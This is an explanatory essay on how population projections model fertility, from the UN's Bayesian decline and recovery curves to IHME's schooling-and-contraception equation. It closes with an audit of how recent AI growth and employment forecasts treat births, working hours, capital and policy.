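Up to the 2008 edition of the UN's population projections, analysts picked each country's future fertility from three standard patterns of decline. They assumed that a country would stay at 1.85 children per woman once it fell to that level, and that countries already below it would climb towards it by 0.05 every five years. Raftery and colleagues replaced the analysts' choice with a statistical estimate. The UN took its central fertility path from their model in the 2010 edition and used the full method for its official projections from 2015, according to *Probabilistic Estimation and Projection of the Annual Total Fertility Rate* (Liu, Ševčíková and Raftery, 2022).

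The model relies on a regularity. Fertility has generally started somewhere between four and eight children per woman, fallen slowly at first, then fastest about half way down, then slowly again. So the demographers made the pace of decline depend on the current level of fertility. If *f* is the total fertility rate, then five years later it is

*f*(next) = *f* − *g*(*f*) + chance

*g*(*f*) = *D*/(1 + e^(−4.39(*f* − *L*)/*w*)) − *D*/(1 + e^(−4.39(*f* − *H*)/*W*))

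*D* is roughly the most that a country's fertility can fall in five years. *H* is the high level of fertility at which the decline has reached half its full speed, and *L* is the low level at which it has slowed to half speed again. *W* and *w* set how gradually the decline speeds up and slows down. With *D* = 0.5, *H* = 6, *L* = 2, and *W* and *w* both 1.5, fertility falls by 0.03 in five years in a country with seven children per woman, by 0.25 at six, by 0.5 at four, and by 0.25 at two.

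Most countries have at most twelve five-year observations, which is very few for estimating five numbers. The demographers therefore use a *Bayesian* method, starting with a range of plausible values and narrowing it as they add data. They treat each country's five numbers as draws from a worldwide distribution, so the history of Brazil or Thailand informs the estimate for Kenya. Liu and colleagues later rebuilt the model to run on yearly data and found that departures from the curve persist. In some large countries, if fertility falls by 0.1 more than the curve predicts in one year, it falls on average by about 0.07 more than predicted in the next, so they added a term for this.

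Once the decline ends, a different equation takes over:

*f*(next) = μ + ρ(*f* − μ) + chance

Here μ is a long-run mean, and ρ is the share of the gap between a country's fertility and that mean that remains after five years. In the 2010 version μ was 2.1, the level at which a generation replaces itself, and Raftery and colleagues estimated ρ at 0.89. A country with 1.3 children per woman is 0.8 below the mean, so the model forecasts 1.39 after five years, 1.65 after 25 and 1.85 after 50.

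This is damping feedback without a mechanism. In the model, fertility recovers because it is low, whatever has happened to wages, rents or the age of marriage. The demographers also estimated ρ from only 54 observations in 21 countries, and they included a country only after its fertility had risen for two consecutive five-year periods while below two children per woman. This biased the sample towards countries where fertility had already begun to recover. In *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories*, the IHME projection described earlier, Vollset, Goren and colleagues (2020) criticise the rule for excluding Thailand, Greece, South Korea and Canada, where fertility was low and had shown no sign of rising.

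The demographers Basten, Coleman and Gu made a similar objection in 2012 about Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. The statistical agencies there projected lower fertility than the UN did, and surveys found little desire for more children. Raftery and colleagues did not fully accept the criticism, but they built a version of their model in which each country has its own long-run mean fertility rate. This made little difference for most of the 21 countries in the sample, but it lowered the mean for Singapore, the only one of the five included, from 2.1 to 1.5.

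That is a good sign for the flexible version, which detected a country that behaved differently. But it cannot do this for a country with no recovery on record. As *Probabilistic Projection of Subnational Total Fertility Rates* (2017) explains, the model gives such a country the worldwide mean, so the places with the most persistently low fertility have the least influence on where it expects low fertility to settle. This partly explains why the UN kept projecting recoveries in Korea. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, who expect world population to peak early, read the record differently. They found the underlying fertility trend still falling in 219 countries and territories, with no clear case of lasting stability, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026).

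### Schooling and contraception

Keyfitz wrote his 1982 article at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. Its demographers, who work with others in the city as the Wittgenstein Centre, classify people by schooling as well as by age and sex. Suppose women who went to secondary school have three children on average and other women have five. If the share with secondary schooling rises from 30 to 60 per cent, average fertility falls from 4.4 to 3.8, even though neither group's behaviour has changed.

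Schooling probably leads women to have fewer children and makes children more expensive to raise. Keyfitz summarises the demographer John Caldwell's argument that families stay large while wealth flows from the young to the old. Caldwell argued that school reverses this flow because it takes children away from work, adds fees and uniforms, and teaches them to expect more from their parents. Keyfitz found the argument convincing but knew of no forecaster who had used it.

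Schooling is also easier to predict than most other causes of low fertility. A girl who leaves school at 14 seldom goes back, so today's enrolment figures are a good guide to how educated mothers will be in fifteen years.

Forecasts made group by group can go wrong when a group's behaviour changes. Keyfitz warned of this using the example of American Catholics, who had slightly more children than other Americans before the baby boom and many more during it. By the mid-1970s the difference had almost gone, so a forecaster who had multiplied a growing Catholic population by its 1960 birth rate would have been badly wrong. The Wittgenstein Centre instead relies on experts' judgement of how each group's rates will change. Vollset and colleagues report that it expects low-fertility countries to converge on 1.75 children per woman by 2200. In sub-Saharan Africa, where schooling is spreading, it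 expects fertility to fall much faster than the UN does.

IHME tried to replace the experts with an equation. Its researchers did not forecast the total fertility rate, which dips when women postpone having children and then rises again. They chose *completed cohort fertility*, the average number of children that women born in a given year have had by the age of 50. In countries below replacement level, the total fertility rate rose in 29 per cent of the yearly observations from 1965 to 2017, and completed fertility in only 14 per cent. Their equation is

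completed fertility = β₀ + β₁ × (met need) + *s*(schooling) + remainder

*Met need* is the share of women wanting contraception who have a modern method. The function *s* is a flexible curve, so an extra year of schooling can matter more at some levels than at others. IHME measures both causes, schooling and met need, when the women are 25. Together they accounted for 80.5 per cent of the variation in completed fertility across countries and over 48 years. Adding the share of people who live in towns barely improved the fit.

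From this, IHME projected 8.8 billion people in 2100, well below the UN's figure. Only a third of the gap came from fertility falling faster in sub-Saharan Africa. The rest came from lower fertility in countries that are, or will be, below replacement, especially China and India. The two organisations therefore disagreed more about what happens after births fall, where there is least evidence, than about how quickly they fall.

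A good fit of this kind does not show that schooling and contraception cause the decline. Over those 48 years, most countries also became richer, more urban and safer for small children, and almost anything that rose steadily would have fitted much of the decline. In a study of why most projections had set world population growth too low, the agricultural scientist O'Sullivan (2023) argues that the historical evidence gives little support to the idea that income, urbanisation or education drove the decline.

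A stricter test of a supposed cause is whether it improves on a forecast made from past fertility alone. *How Do Education and Family Planning Accelerate Fertility Decline?* uses the UN's curve as the benchmark and checks whether earlier changes in schooling and contraception help to predict falls faster than the curve projects. Both did, particularly women's lower secondary schooling and modern contraception, and contraception had the larger effect. This is better evidence than a high overall fit, but some third factor, such as a determined government, could still have brought about the clinics, the schools and the smaller families.

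IHME also had to forecast its two causes, education and contraception. It continued each country's past rate of change, giving more weight to recent years, and converted the results into births. The conversion is most useful for estimating what would happen if those trends changed. IHME calculates that if every country met the UN's development targets for education and contraception, the world would have 6.3 billion people in 2100, 2.5 billion fewer than in its main projection.

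### Large and small generations

Unlike these methods, Easterlin's theory lets the number of people affect the number of births. He argued that couples compare what they can earn with the standard of living they grew up with, and have more children when the comparison is favourable, as it was for the small generation born in the 1930s. This explains why Americans had fewer children in the 1960s than in the 1950s even though they were richer, which average income cannot explain.

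In the 1970s Ronald Lee, an economist and demographer, worked out the mathematics of populations that respond to their own size in this way. The essence fits on one line. Let *b* be the percentage by which a generation exceeds the size at which it would just replace itself, and suppose that couples have β per cent fewer children for each one per cent of excess. For small departures, the excess in the next generation is

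*b*(next) = (1 − β) *b*

If β is 0.5, a generation 20 per cent too large is followed by one 10 per cent too large, and the excess dies away. If β is 1.5, the next generation is 10 per cent too small and the one after that 5 per cent too large, so births rise and fall in waves two generations long. If β is above 2, the waves grow. The economist Paul Samuelson worked out a version with curved relationships, in which the waves need not die out.

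Waves two generations long help to distinguish a response from an echo. A large generation whose couples behave like everybody else's will also produce a bulge of babies, but after one generation. The length of the waves does not show what people are responding to, however. The demographer John Grauman suggested that people who grew up with one sibling think children are easy and have three or four, while those from crowded homes have fewer. That would also produce waves two generations long, and Keyfitz asked whether any data could tell the two explanations apart.

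Easterlin's theory implied that American births per woman would rise in the 1980s, because the small generation that followed the baby boom would be reaching its twenties. Keyfitz, who called the theory "the most convincing explanation of the baby boom that we have", wrote in 1982 that demographers were watching the figures from month to month.

The US total fertility rate rose from 1.84 in 1980 to 2.08 in 1990, but most of the increase did not come from the smaller generation that was expected to produce it. Women aged 20 to 24 belonged to that generation by 1990, and their birth rate barely changed, from 115 per thousand to 117. About two thirds of the increase came from women in their thirties, who in 1990 were baby boomers from the largest generation, having children they had put off. The smallest cohorts, born in the mid-1970s, reached their mid-twenties around 2000 without any boom.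 In Italy, fertility fell from about 1.6 in 1980 to about 1.3 in 1990.

Keyfitz had firmly believed that the effect existed, but thought that women's move into paid work might hide it. Economists in the tradition of Gary Becker also expected an opposing effect, since higher wages for women mean that they lose more income by spending time on children, and husbands' and wives' wages tend to rise and fall together. These explanations may well be right, but a forecast that relies on an effect hidden by stronger ones will still get the number of births wrong, just as it would if the effect didn't exist.

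### Births inside a growth model

Economists who want the whole loop put births into a model of economic growth. The usual device comes from Becker and Robert Barro, who described parents as choosing between their own consumption and the number and welfare of their children:

*U* = *v*(*c*) + α *n*^(1−ε) *U*(next)

*U* is the parents' well-being, *v*(*c*) their satisfaction from consuming *c*, *n* the number of children, and *U*(next) each child's future well-being. The weight α measures how much parents care about their children, and ε, between 0 and 1, makes each additional child count for a little less than the last. Raising children takes time and money, so parents have fewer when each child takes more of either.

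Lanz, Dietz and Swanson (2015), in *Global population growth, technology and Malthusian constraints*, combine this choice with a manufacturing sector, a farming sector and a fixed stock of land that becomes more expensive to convert as farmers use more of it. In their model, population growth can slow itself because more people need more food, which takes land and labour to produce. Technical progress also slows population growth by raising the cost of bringing up a child. The economists estimated the strength of these links from world data for 1960 to 2010, then ran the model to 2100.

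The economists projected 12.4 billion people, more than either the UN or IHME expects. In their model, investment and better technology raised yields enough that land did not limit population. Technical progress slowed, so raising children cost less than it would have with faster progress, and parents had more of them. The model tracks the fifty years of data closely, but the economists had chosen the strength of its links to match those same years, and Pearl and Reed's logistic curve also fitted the past. The projection depends heavily on the future pace of technology, which very few people would claim to know better than next century's birth rate.

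### Ranges

For decades the UN published a high and a low projection alongside its main one. They assumed that women in every country would have, on average, half a child more or half a child fewer than in the main projection. Keyfitz objected to such variants because nobody said whether the outcome was almost certain to fall between them or had only an even chance of doing so. The variants also assume that fertility in every country differs from the main projection in the same direction, every year until the end of the century.

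Forecasters can instead give a range based on their past errors. Country projections thirty years ahead missed by 17 per cent on average. If errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, about four projections in five will come within 27 per cent, so a country with a projected 50 million people could expect somewhere between 36 and 64 million. This method needs no theory of births, but it works only if future errors are as large as past ones and do not lean in one direction. The UN's projections for South Korea did lean in one direction, as successive editions projected a recovery in births that did not come.

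The UN's current method uses simulation instead. In the 2014 version, Raftery and colleagues drew 2,000 possible paths of fertility and 2,000 of life expectancy for each country, ran every pair through the age-group arithmetic, and took the range from the results. For Egypt in 2100, four fifths of the simulated populations were between 96 and 184 million. The number of Egyptians aged 20 to 64 for each person aged 65 or over fell from 10.7 to between 1.0 and 2.0, so Egypt's ageing is far more certain than the size of its future population. When the researchers estimated the model on data up to 1990 and projected to 2010, the ranges were about as wide as they should have been.

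These ranges describe only the uncertainty inside the model. The 2014 version took migration and the starting population as given and omitted 38 countries with severe HIV epidemics. A simulation also cannot include the possibility that its own equations are wrong. The UN's 2019 projection for the world in 2100 was 10.9 billion, with a 95 per cent range of 9.4 to 12.7 billion. IHME's best estimate, 8.8 billion, falls below that range. IHME's own range, 6.8 to 11.8 billion, excludes the 12.4 billion projected by Lanz and colleagues. Treating any one of these ranges as the full uncertainty would therefore be overconfident.

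### Is it worth modelling the causes?

Keyfitz reviewed the theories of his day and concluded that they were almost no use to forecasters. His best-known example is the business cycle. Births fall in depressions and rise in good times, and in a French survey 78 per cent of people thought that insecure jobs would lead couples to delay a child they wanted. The link was clear, but to use it a forecaster must know how the economy will behave over the next 20 or 50 years, and so must "solve a relatively easy question by first answering a more difficult one".

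Another of his reasons was that theories often predict the direction of an effect but not its timing. Everyone expected births in poor countries to fall after deaths had fallen, but a fall that takes 30 years instead of five can leave more than twice as many people. Relationships between variables also change, as Lucas had warned economists in 1976. Asking women how many children they intend to have helps little, because they answer on the assumption that conditions will stay the same, and most of the children they have in mind are born within a decade.

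A cause is worth including in a forecast when forecasters can predict it well enough, relative to the strength of its effect, to beat the trend they already have. Suppose one extra year of schooling lowers fertility by 0.3 children, everything other than schooling contributes a typical error of 0.4, and extending the fertility trend directly gives a typical error of 0.6. If the forecaster is typically wrong about schooling by one year, the causal model's combined error is 0.5 (the square root of 0.3² + 0.4²), so it is more accurate than the trend. If the forecaster is typically wrong by two years, the combined error is 0.72 and the causal model is less accurate than the trend, even though its theory is correct.

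Schooling passes this test for about fifteen or twenty years, because the future mothers are already in class, but the business cycle fails it almost at once. Forecasts of death rates fit the same pattern. Girosi and King built a method for forecasting mortality that can use outside causes. Raftery and colleagues report that it beat the standard method on average in 48 countries over short periods, but they consider it unproven over longer ones because the causes are hard to predict beyond a few decades.

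The economist Warren Sanderson's 1998 paper *Knowledge Can Improve Forecasts*, a reply to Keyfitz's *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?*, reviewed projection models that include social and economic causes. Such a model can be useful even if its forecast is not the best available, because averaging it with another forecast can reduce the error. If a trend projection turns out 6 per cent too high and a causal one 4 per cent too low, their average is 1 per cent too high. This gain depends on the two forecasts having different errors, which they will not if the causes in the model are themselves projected by extending past trends.

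Vollset and colleagues report the most direct comparison, in which IHME's equation had smaller errors on held-back years than the fertility models the UN has used. This favours including causes, but the test covered few years compared with the eighty that IHME was projecting. The rule also implies that the advantage should shrink as the schooling of future mothers becomes harder to predict. The case for including causes in long-range forecasts therefore rests more on theory than on past accuracy.

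Keyfitz went back to extrapolation, though he said he would still trust a demographer over an outsider because forecasting needs judgement at many points. He thought causal knowledge was essential, however, for advising a government on what would happen if it changed a law. IHME's scenarios for schooling and contraception serve that purpose, whatever the merits of its main projection.

Most official population projections still include no feedback from the economy. The UN's fertility equations use only past fertility, and Vollset and colleagues call the UN's projections "sophisticated curve-fitting exercises". There are decent reasons for the omission. Many countries lack reliable data on the causes of population change, economists disagree about the size and sometimes the direction of the effects, and economic forecasts for 2070 are worse than population forecasts for that year. Governments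 also make forecasting harder by acting on the projections. Joel Cohen, in *World Population*, gives the example of Italy or Japan changing its immigration policy because of a projected decline.

Projections that leave the economy out of their equations still reflect it, because the past fall in fertility already includes the effects of rising incomes, new jobs for women and costlier schooling on family size. A projection that extends this fall implicitly assumes that the economy will keep changing at roughly its old pace and that couples will keep responding in the old way. That is reasonable when growth is ordinary, but it cannot show how births would change if incomes doubled in a decade, because no country in the data has seen incomes rise that fast at the fertility levels now common in rich countries.

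In *Forecasting Population in an Uncertain World*, Lee (2025) writes that population forecasting was "a dull backwater" a few decades ago but now has customers such as insurers and pension planners. Pension planners test a scheme against thousands of simulated populations to see how often it goes bankrupt. Some fertility forecasts now allow for schooling and the postponement of births. But Lee stresses that the economy, the natural environment and birth and death rates have changed in surprising ways in recent decades, and he wants new methods, including Bayesian ones that bring in outside information. He is most hopeful about *microsimulation*, in which forecasters simulate individual lives, including schooling, marriages and children, and add up the results.

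Demographers most need to model changing behaviour where fertility is already low. About two thirds of the world's people live in countries with fertility below replacement, according to the demographer Anne Goujon's *The demographic future that we do not know about* (2025). The UN's curve for the fall from high fertility is based on the history of nearly every country, but it applies to fewer and fewer of them. For most of the world's people, the projection now depends on how many children couples have after that fall ends, and Raftery and colleagues estimated that part of the model from 54 observations.

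## What AI growth and job forecasts hold fixed

Economists who forecast the effects of AI usually take their figures for the future workforce from population projections by a statistical office or the UN. Those projections do not model the economy. Most of the economists also hold working hours and government policy fixed. Among the main models published from 2023 to 2026, none lets AI change the birth rate, and only one lets people choose their hours.

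### Tasks multiplied by savings

The simplest growth forecast multiplies the share of all costs that goes on work AI will affect by the proportion of those costs that AI will save. Suppose a country spends $100 billion producing everything it makes, and AI cuts $5 billion of that cost by a fifth. The same output now costs $99 billion, so productivity is about 1 per cent higher. Economists call this a gain in *total factor productivity*, meaning output that the quantities of labour and capital do not account for.

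The shortcut rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Buyers will probably want more of whatever has become cheaper, but for a small change in an efficient economy this adds almost nothing to total productivity, because the extra units are worth only about what they cost to make. A forecaster can therefore ignore changes in demand, but only when forecasting total productivity. The theorem does not show which workers will keep their jobs. It also does not cover changes in how much people work or invest, which affect national output in addition to the productivity gain.

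In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used this method to argue that AI's effect would be modest. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists the inputs. AI could do or help with 20 per cent of US tasks, and firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years, which makes 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks would fall by 27 per cent. Total costs, which include equipment, would fall by 14.4 per cent, according to Wang and Wong (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*. The whole forecast is then

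0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or 0.66 per cent more productivity after ten years.

A year earlier, Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of the bank Goldman Sachs forecast that AI would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to the growth of US output per worker for ten years after businesses widely adopted it. That is more than twenty times Acemoglu's annual figure, although the two measures of productivity differ. In December 2024 the OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, published a forecast between the two, of 0.25 to 0.6 points a year of total factor productivity. Its economists assumed a 30 per cent saving on each affected task and modelled how industries buy from one another. They also allowed for slow-improving industries to take up a growing share of spending, which holds back average productivity growth.

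The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, used Acemoglu's method in September 2025. It treated 40 per cent of GDP as exposed to AI, borrowed the 23 per cent, and assumed that savings on labour costs would rise from 25 to 40 per cent over several decades. Multiplying 0.40 by 0.23 by 0.40 gives 3.7 per cent, its forecast of the gain in both productivity and GDP by 2075. Its forecast for 2035 is 1.5 per cent. The gains in productivity and GDP can be equal only if AI leaves the amounts of labour and capital unchanged.

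The inputs from 2023 and 2024 are out of date. The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, and the OECD was writing when fewer than 5 per cent of US firms used AI. By late 2025 the share was 18 per cent, according to *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026). Korinek and colleagues also estimate that by mid-2026 AI was doing or assisting about 1.4 per cent of the work in the US economy, nearly a third of what Acemoglu expected after ten years. But forecasters who multiply larger shares by larger cost savings still assume that people will go on working, saving and having children as before.

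### Exposure and job losses

The task shares in these calculations come from *exposure measures*, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. Newspapers often report these measures as the number of jobs at risk. Briggs and Kodnani judged that AI could help with tasks of up to medium difficulty in 13 of the 39 kinds of work activity in a US government database of occupations. On that basis, about two thirds of jobs were exposed to some degree. But they expected AI to replace workers in only 7 per cent of US jobs and to assist them in 63 per cent.

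The difference came from a rule that Briggs and Kodnani used. They counted workers as probably replaced if at least half of their job's tasks were exposed, and as assisted if between 10 and 49 per cent were. A difference of one or two percentage points in exposure could therefore move a worker from one group to the other. The Penn Wharton group used the same 50 per cent cutoff and found 42 per cent of jobs above it, but it called those jobs "exposed" and did not claim that they would disappear.

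A newer kind of measure counts how much people use AI instead of what AI could do. Korinek and colleagues rely on one that scores each occupation by the share of its working time spent on tasks for which people already make significant use of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Use that only assists a worker counts for half. The average score is 22 per cent in office, sales, managerial and professional occupations and 1 per cent in all others. This is firmer evidence than a rating of what AI might do, but it measures work rather than job losses, which depend on employers' decisions.

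Suppose a firm employs 100 people to prepare tax returns. AI could help with 40 per cent of their work, the firm uses it for half of that, and AI halves the time those tasks take. Each return then takes 10 per cent less labour. If the firm sells the same number of returns, it needs 90 people. If lower prices bring in 20 per cent more customers, it needs 108. The exposure score, which is the share of work AI could help with, is 40 per cent in both cases.

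Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario shows the same gap for a whole economy. In it, AI does or assists 12 per cent of all work by 2030, and nearly a fifth of the work in office, sales, managerial and professional jobs. In these jobs, AI does three quarters of that work by itself, and new tasks replace a quarter of what it takes over, so people lose about 11 per cent of their work. But the economy is also larger, which raises demand for the remaining work, so employment in these jobs falls by only 3.9 per cent.

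Finding out whether exposed occupations are losing jobs therefore requires separate employment data. The St. Louis Fed (2025) compared exposure and actual adoption with changes in unemployment by occupation, and *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) examined how occupations fared between 2019 and 2024. Exposure may be somewhat informative about young workers. Wang and Wong cite a finding by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations had fallen by 13 per cent relative to others. That finding covers one group of workers over a few years, and the exposure scores alone could not have predicted the size of the fall.

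### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

In September 2026, Korinek and colleagues published a model for the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic. The model has the best-documented assumptions of the recent forecasts. It splits US workers into two groups and assumes that AI affects the work of only one. That *cognitive* group covers management, professional, sales and office occupations, which make up 62 per cent of employment. The other group is everyone else, from electricians to care workers.

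A scenario consists mainly of assumptions about AI in 2030. Korinek and colleagues choose how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, how large the saving is, how much AI does without a worker, and how many new tasks appear for people. They also choose how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation. The model then calculates output, wages and unemployment month by month.

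| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Assumed for 2030** | | | |
| Work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving where AI is used | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Share of AI work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Calculated for 2030** | | | |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
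| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wage, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Acemoglu's multiplication is still at the centre of this. For the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues multiply labour's share of income by the work AI can affect, the share of it done with AI, and the saving, which they measure in logarithms:

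0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Total factor productivity therefore rises by about 3 per cent. GDP rises by more, 8.3 per cent, because automated work needs machines, which makes capital more profitable, and investors supply 13.8 per cent more of it. Capital earns a little over 40 per cent of income in this scenario, so the extra capital adds between 5 and 6 per cent to output. A forecaster who held capital fixed would have left out this response by investors and reported less than half as much growth.

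Workers respond in this model too. They quit more often when jobs are easy to find, and those who lose cognitive jobs search in both groups of occupations. Firms that are short of staff advertise more jobs. When a task becomes cheaper, buyers want more of it, so half of the labour saved when AI assists a worker goes into doing more of the same task. The model also includes a check on whether firms would return automated work to people, which they would do if the price of capital rose relative to that of labour by more than AI saves.

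But the scenarios assume that AI doesn't change how many people want to work. The labour force grows by 0.33 per cent a year in all of them, as it does without AI. In the extreme scenario, nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers are unemployed, other workers earn a third more than they would have, and the owners of capital receive 81 per cent more income. Yet nobody retires early, gives up looking for work, takes a second job or goes part-time in response.

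Korinek and colleagues state this assumption and list many other omissions, including catastrophes, politics, business cycles and financial crises. In their model, job losses don't cause a slump in spending that leads to more job losses. Workers differ only in their occupational group and in whether they are employed, and a displaced lawyer who becomes a plumber earns a plumber's full wage at once. The model also leaves out explicit saving decisions and rapid progress in robotics, and faster research doesn't speed up automation. The robotics omission is the main reason the model stops at 2030. Including a slump in spending would make the employment figures worse, while letting faster research speed up automation would raise growth. Their list doesn't include choices about working hours.

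The Institute also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 and ran their answers through the model. The median respondent's answers implied a GDP 8.6 per cent higher in 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The Institute asked when AI would be able to do eight kinds of task, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job. It did not ask what respondents themselves would do if these things happened.

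Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say that they are not predictions. The scenarios are therefore projections, though people may still use them for planning as if they were forecasts.

### Models in which more responds

Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI built *GATE* (2025), a model of the world economy in which investment in computing power allows AI to automate more tasks. This raises output, and part of the extra output is reinvested in computing power. Under its default settings, the model projects that world output will be growing by 30 per cent a year by 2035. Cunningham quotes Erdil as saying he does not personally expect growth of that kind in the United States within ten years.

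Saving and investment respond strongly in GATE, but an imaginary planner chooses the investment that is best for the average household over time. In the basic version, the planner knows how automation will unfold. The best amount to invest in AI in 2025, according to the model, was about $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Actual investors spent a small fraction of that. Users can make the planner more cautious by adding uncertainty or lowering the perceived return on research. They also set policy, and can tax computing hardware or cap the size of AI training runs.

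The number of human workers in GATE grows at a rate set in advance, and nobody chooses between work and leisure. The structure of the model makes this a significant choice, because tasks are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the others. Suppose that AI takes over half of all tasks and does ten times as much of each as people used to. The workers move to the other half, where they can now do twice as much of each task. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, total work done is a harmonic mean:

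1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/2) = 3.33

If everyone works 10 per cent less, the 2 becomes 1.8 and the total falls to 3.05, a drop of more than 8 per cent, even though AI does as much work as before. The more AI does, the more output depends on the tasks that only people can do, until AI can do those as well. GATE offers users only two assumptions about displaced workers, that they move to the remaining tasks without difficulty or that they never work again. The set of tasks is fixed, so no new ones appear.

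Wang and Wong, of Washington University in St. Louis and the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, built a model around a different response. In it, AI improves by learning from the people who use it at work, and also decays as errors build up:

growth of AI's capability = μ*H* − δ

*H* is the share of the workforce that is employed, μ the speed at which AI learns from workers, and δ the speed of decay. As AI improves it replaces more workers, which leaves fewer for it to learn from. This damping feedback makes the process settle where learning and decay balance, at *H* = δ/μ. With Wang and Wong's values of δ = 0.462 and μ = 0.632, employment falls from 95 per cent of the workforce to 73 per cent. Their headline result is this 23 per cent loss of employment, half of it within five years, while output per worker more than triples. Firms respond by creating jobs, which slows the fall but doesn't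 change where it ends.

The result depends almost entirely on μ, which Wang and Wong derive from two figures. One is the "learning rate" in machine-learning textbooks, usually 0.001, which sets how much a program adjusts a network at each step of training. Wang and Wong apply it once per working hour, for no obvious reason. The other is the share of workers who use AI, which they set at 30 per cent, from a survey range of 20 to 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the same formula puts long-run employment at about 55 per cent of the workforce. At 20 per cent, AI decays faster than it learns even when everyone has a job, so it never grows.

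Wang and Wong also turn an exposure score into a rate at which firms get the chance to replace workers. Occupations average 3.47 on a scale of 1 to 5 for suitability to machine learning, and Wang and Wong convert this to a rate of 0.618. In their formula, the rate affects how fast employment falls but not how many jobs are lost in the long run. They hold the size of the workforce fixed and assume that everyone in it is either employed or looking for work. Their forecast includes no new policy, but they calculate that the best response would be a subsidy for jobs at risk from AI, worth 26.6 per cent of output in the short run and over 50 per cent later.

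The model in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) leaves the most room for human choice. It divides the world into 17 regions whose people live for up to 100 years and decide each year how much to work, spend and save. Regions adopt new automating technology only when it is profitable, so those with low wages wait. Governments adjust income and consumption taxes to keep debt constant relative to GDP, and payroll taxes to fund pensions. But people cannot change their skill level, and each region's retirement age is fixed.

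Benzell and colleagues run the model with three speeds of automation, in which capital's share of US income in 2050 is 37, 44 or 60 per cent. The United States produces 14.4 per cent of world output in 2100 on the slowest path and 25.3 per cent on the fastest, because capital flows to the countries that use the new technology. Births, deaths and migration come from UN projections. Benzell and colleagues compare several of these, but none of them changes with the speed of automation. In an earlier paper, Benzell and Ye found that a similar fast path would raise US output in 2050 by 71 per cent. Keeping the projections fixed assumes that this extra income would not change the American birth rate.

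### Asking people instead

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* used a survey instead of a model. Between October 2025 and February 2026 it asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 people with excellent forecasting records and 401 members of the public what they expected. Economists gave a 47 per cent chance that by 2030 AI would be able to do things such as coding tasks that take a person five days. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and can run a business as well as a competent chief executive.

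Even so, their forecasts stayed near the trend. The median economist expected growth of 2.5 per cent a year to 2050, against the 2 per cent or so in most official forecasts, and 3.5 per cent in the rapid scenario. In that scenario they expected the share of adults working or seeking work to fall from 62.6 per cent to 59.1 per cent in 2030 and 55 per cent in 2050. They attributed about half of the fall by 2050 to AI. In the working paper on the survey, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) trace most of the disagreement among experts to different views of how very capable AI would affect the economy, and much less to how soon it would arrive.

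A survey can include any response that occurs to the people answering. Some economists wrote that many people might leave the workforce, which would lower GDP. Others mentioned ageing, falling immigration and trade wars. But nobody can tell how much each of these contributed to a forecast of 2.5 per cent, so if the forecast is wrong, it will be hard to learn which judgement was at fault. Policy is the exception, because the Institute asked separately about six policies. In the rapid scenario, economists expected support for retraining to raise workforce participation by one percentage point and a universal basic income to lower it by two. They gave the retraining policy only a 10 per cent chance of becoming law.

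### The audit

In the table, "fixed" means AI cannot change the item, including where the forecaster leaves it out. "Scenario" means the modeller or user chooses its value, and "responding" means the model calculates how it changes. "Judgement" means respondents could take it into account without saying so. The first four rows follow the assumptions Cunningham lists.

| Forecast | Births | Hours and participation | Product demand | Movement of workers and new tasks | Saving and capital | Policy |
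|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| OECD, 2024 | Fixed | Fixed | Scenario | Scenario; no new tasks | Fixed | Fixed |
| Penn Wharton, 2025 | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| *GATE* | Fixed | Fixed | Responding, between tasks | Scenario; no new tasks | Responding | Scenario |
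| Wang and Wong | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Responding; no new tasks | Fixed | Fixed; subsidy calculated separately |
| Benzell and colleagues | Scenario | Responding; retirement age fixed | Fixed | Fixed | Responding | Taxes responding; benefit rules fixed |
| Korinek and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Responding, between tasks | Responding; new tasks by scenario | Responding, on a set schedule | Fixed |
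| Forecasting Research Institute survey | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Judgement | Scenario |
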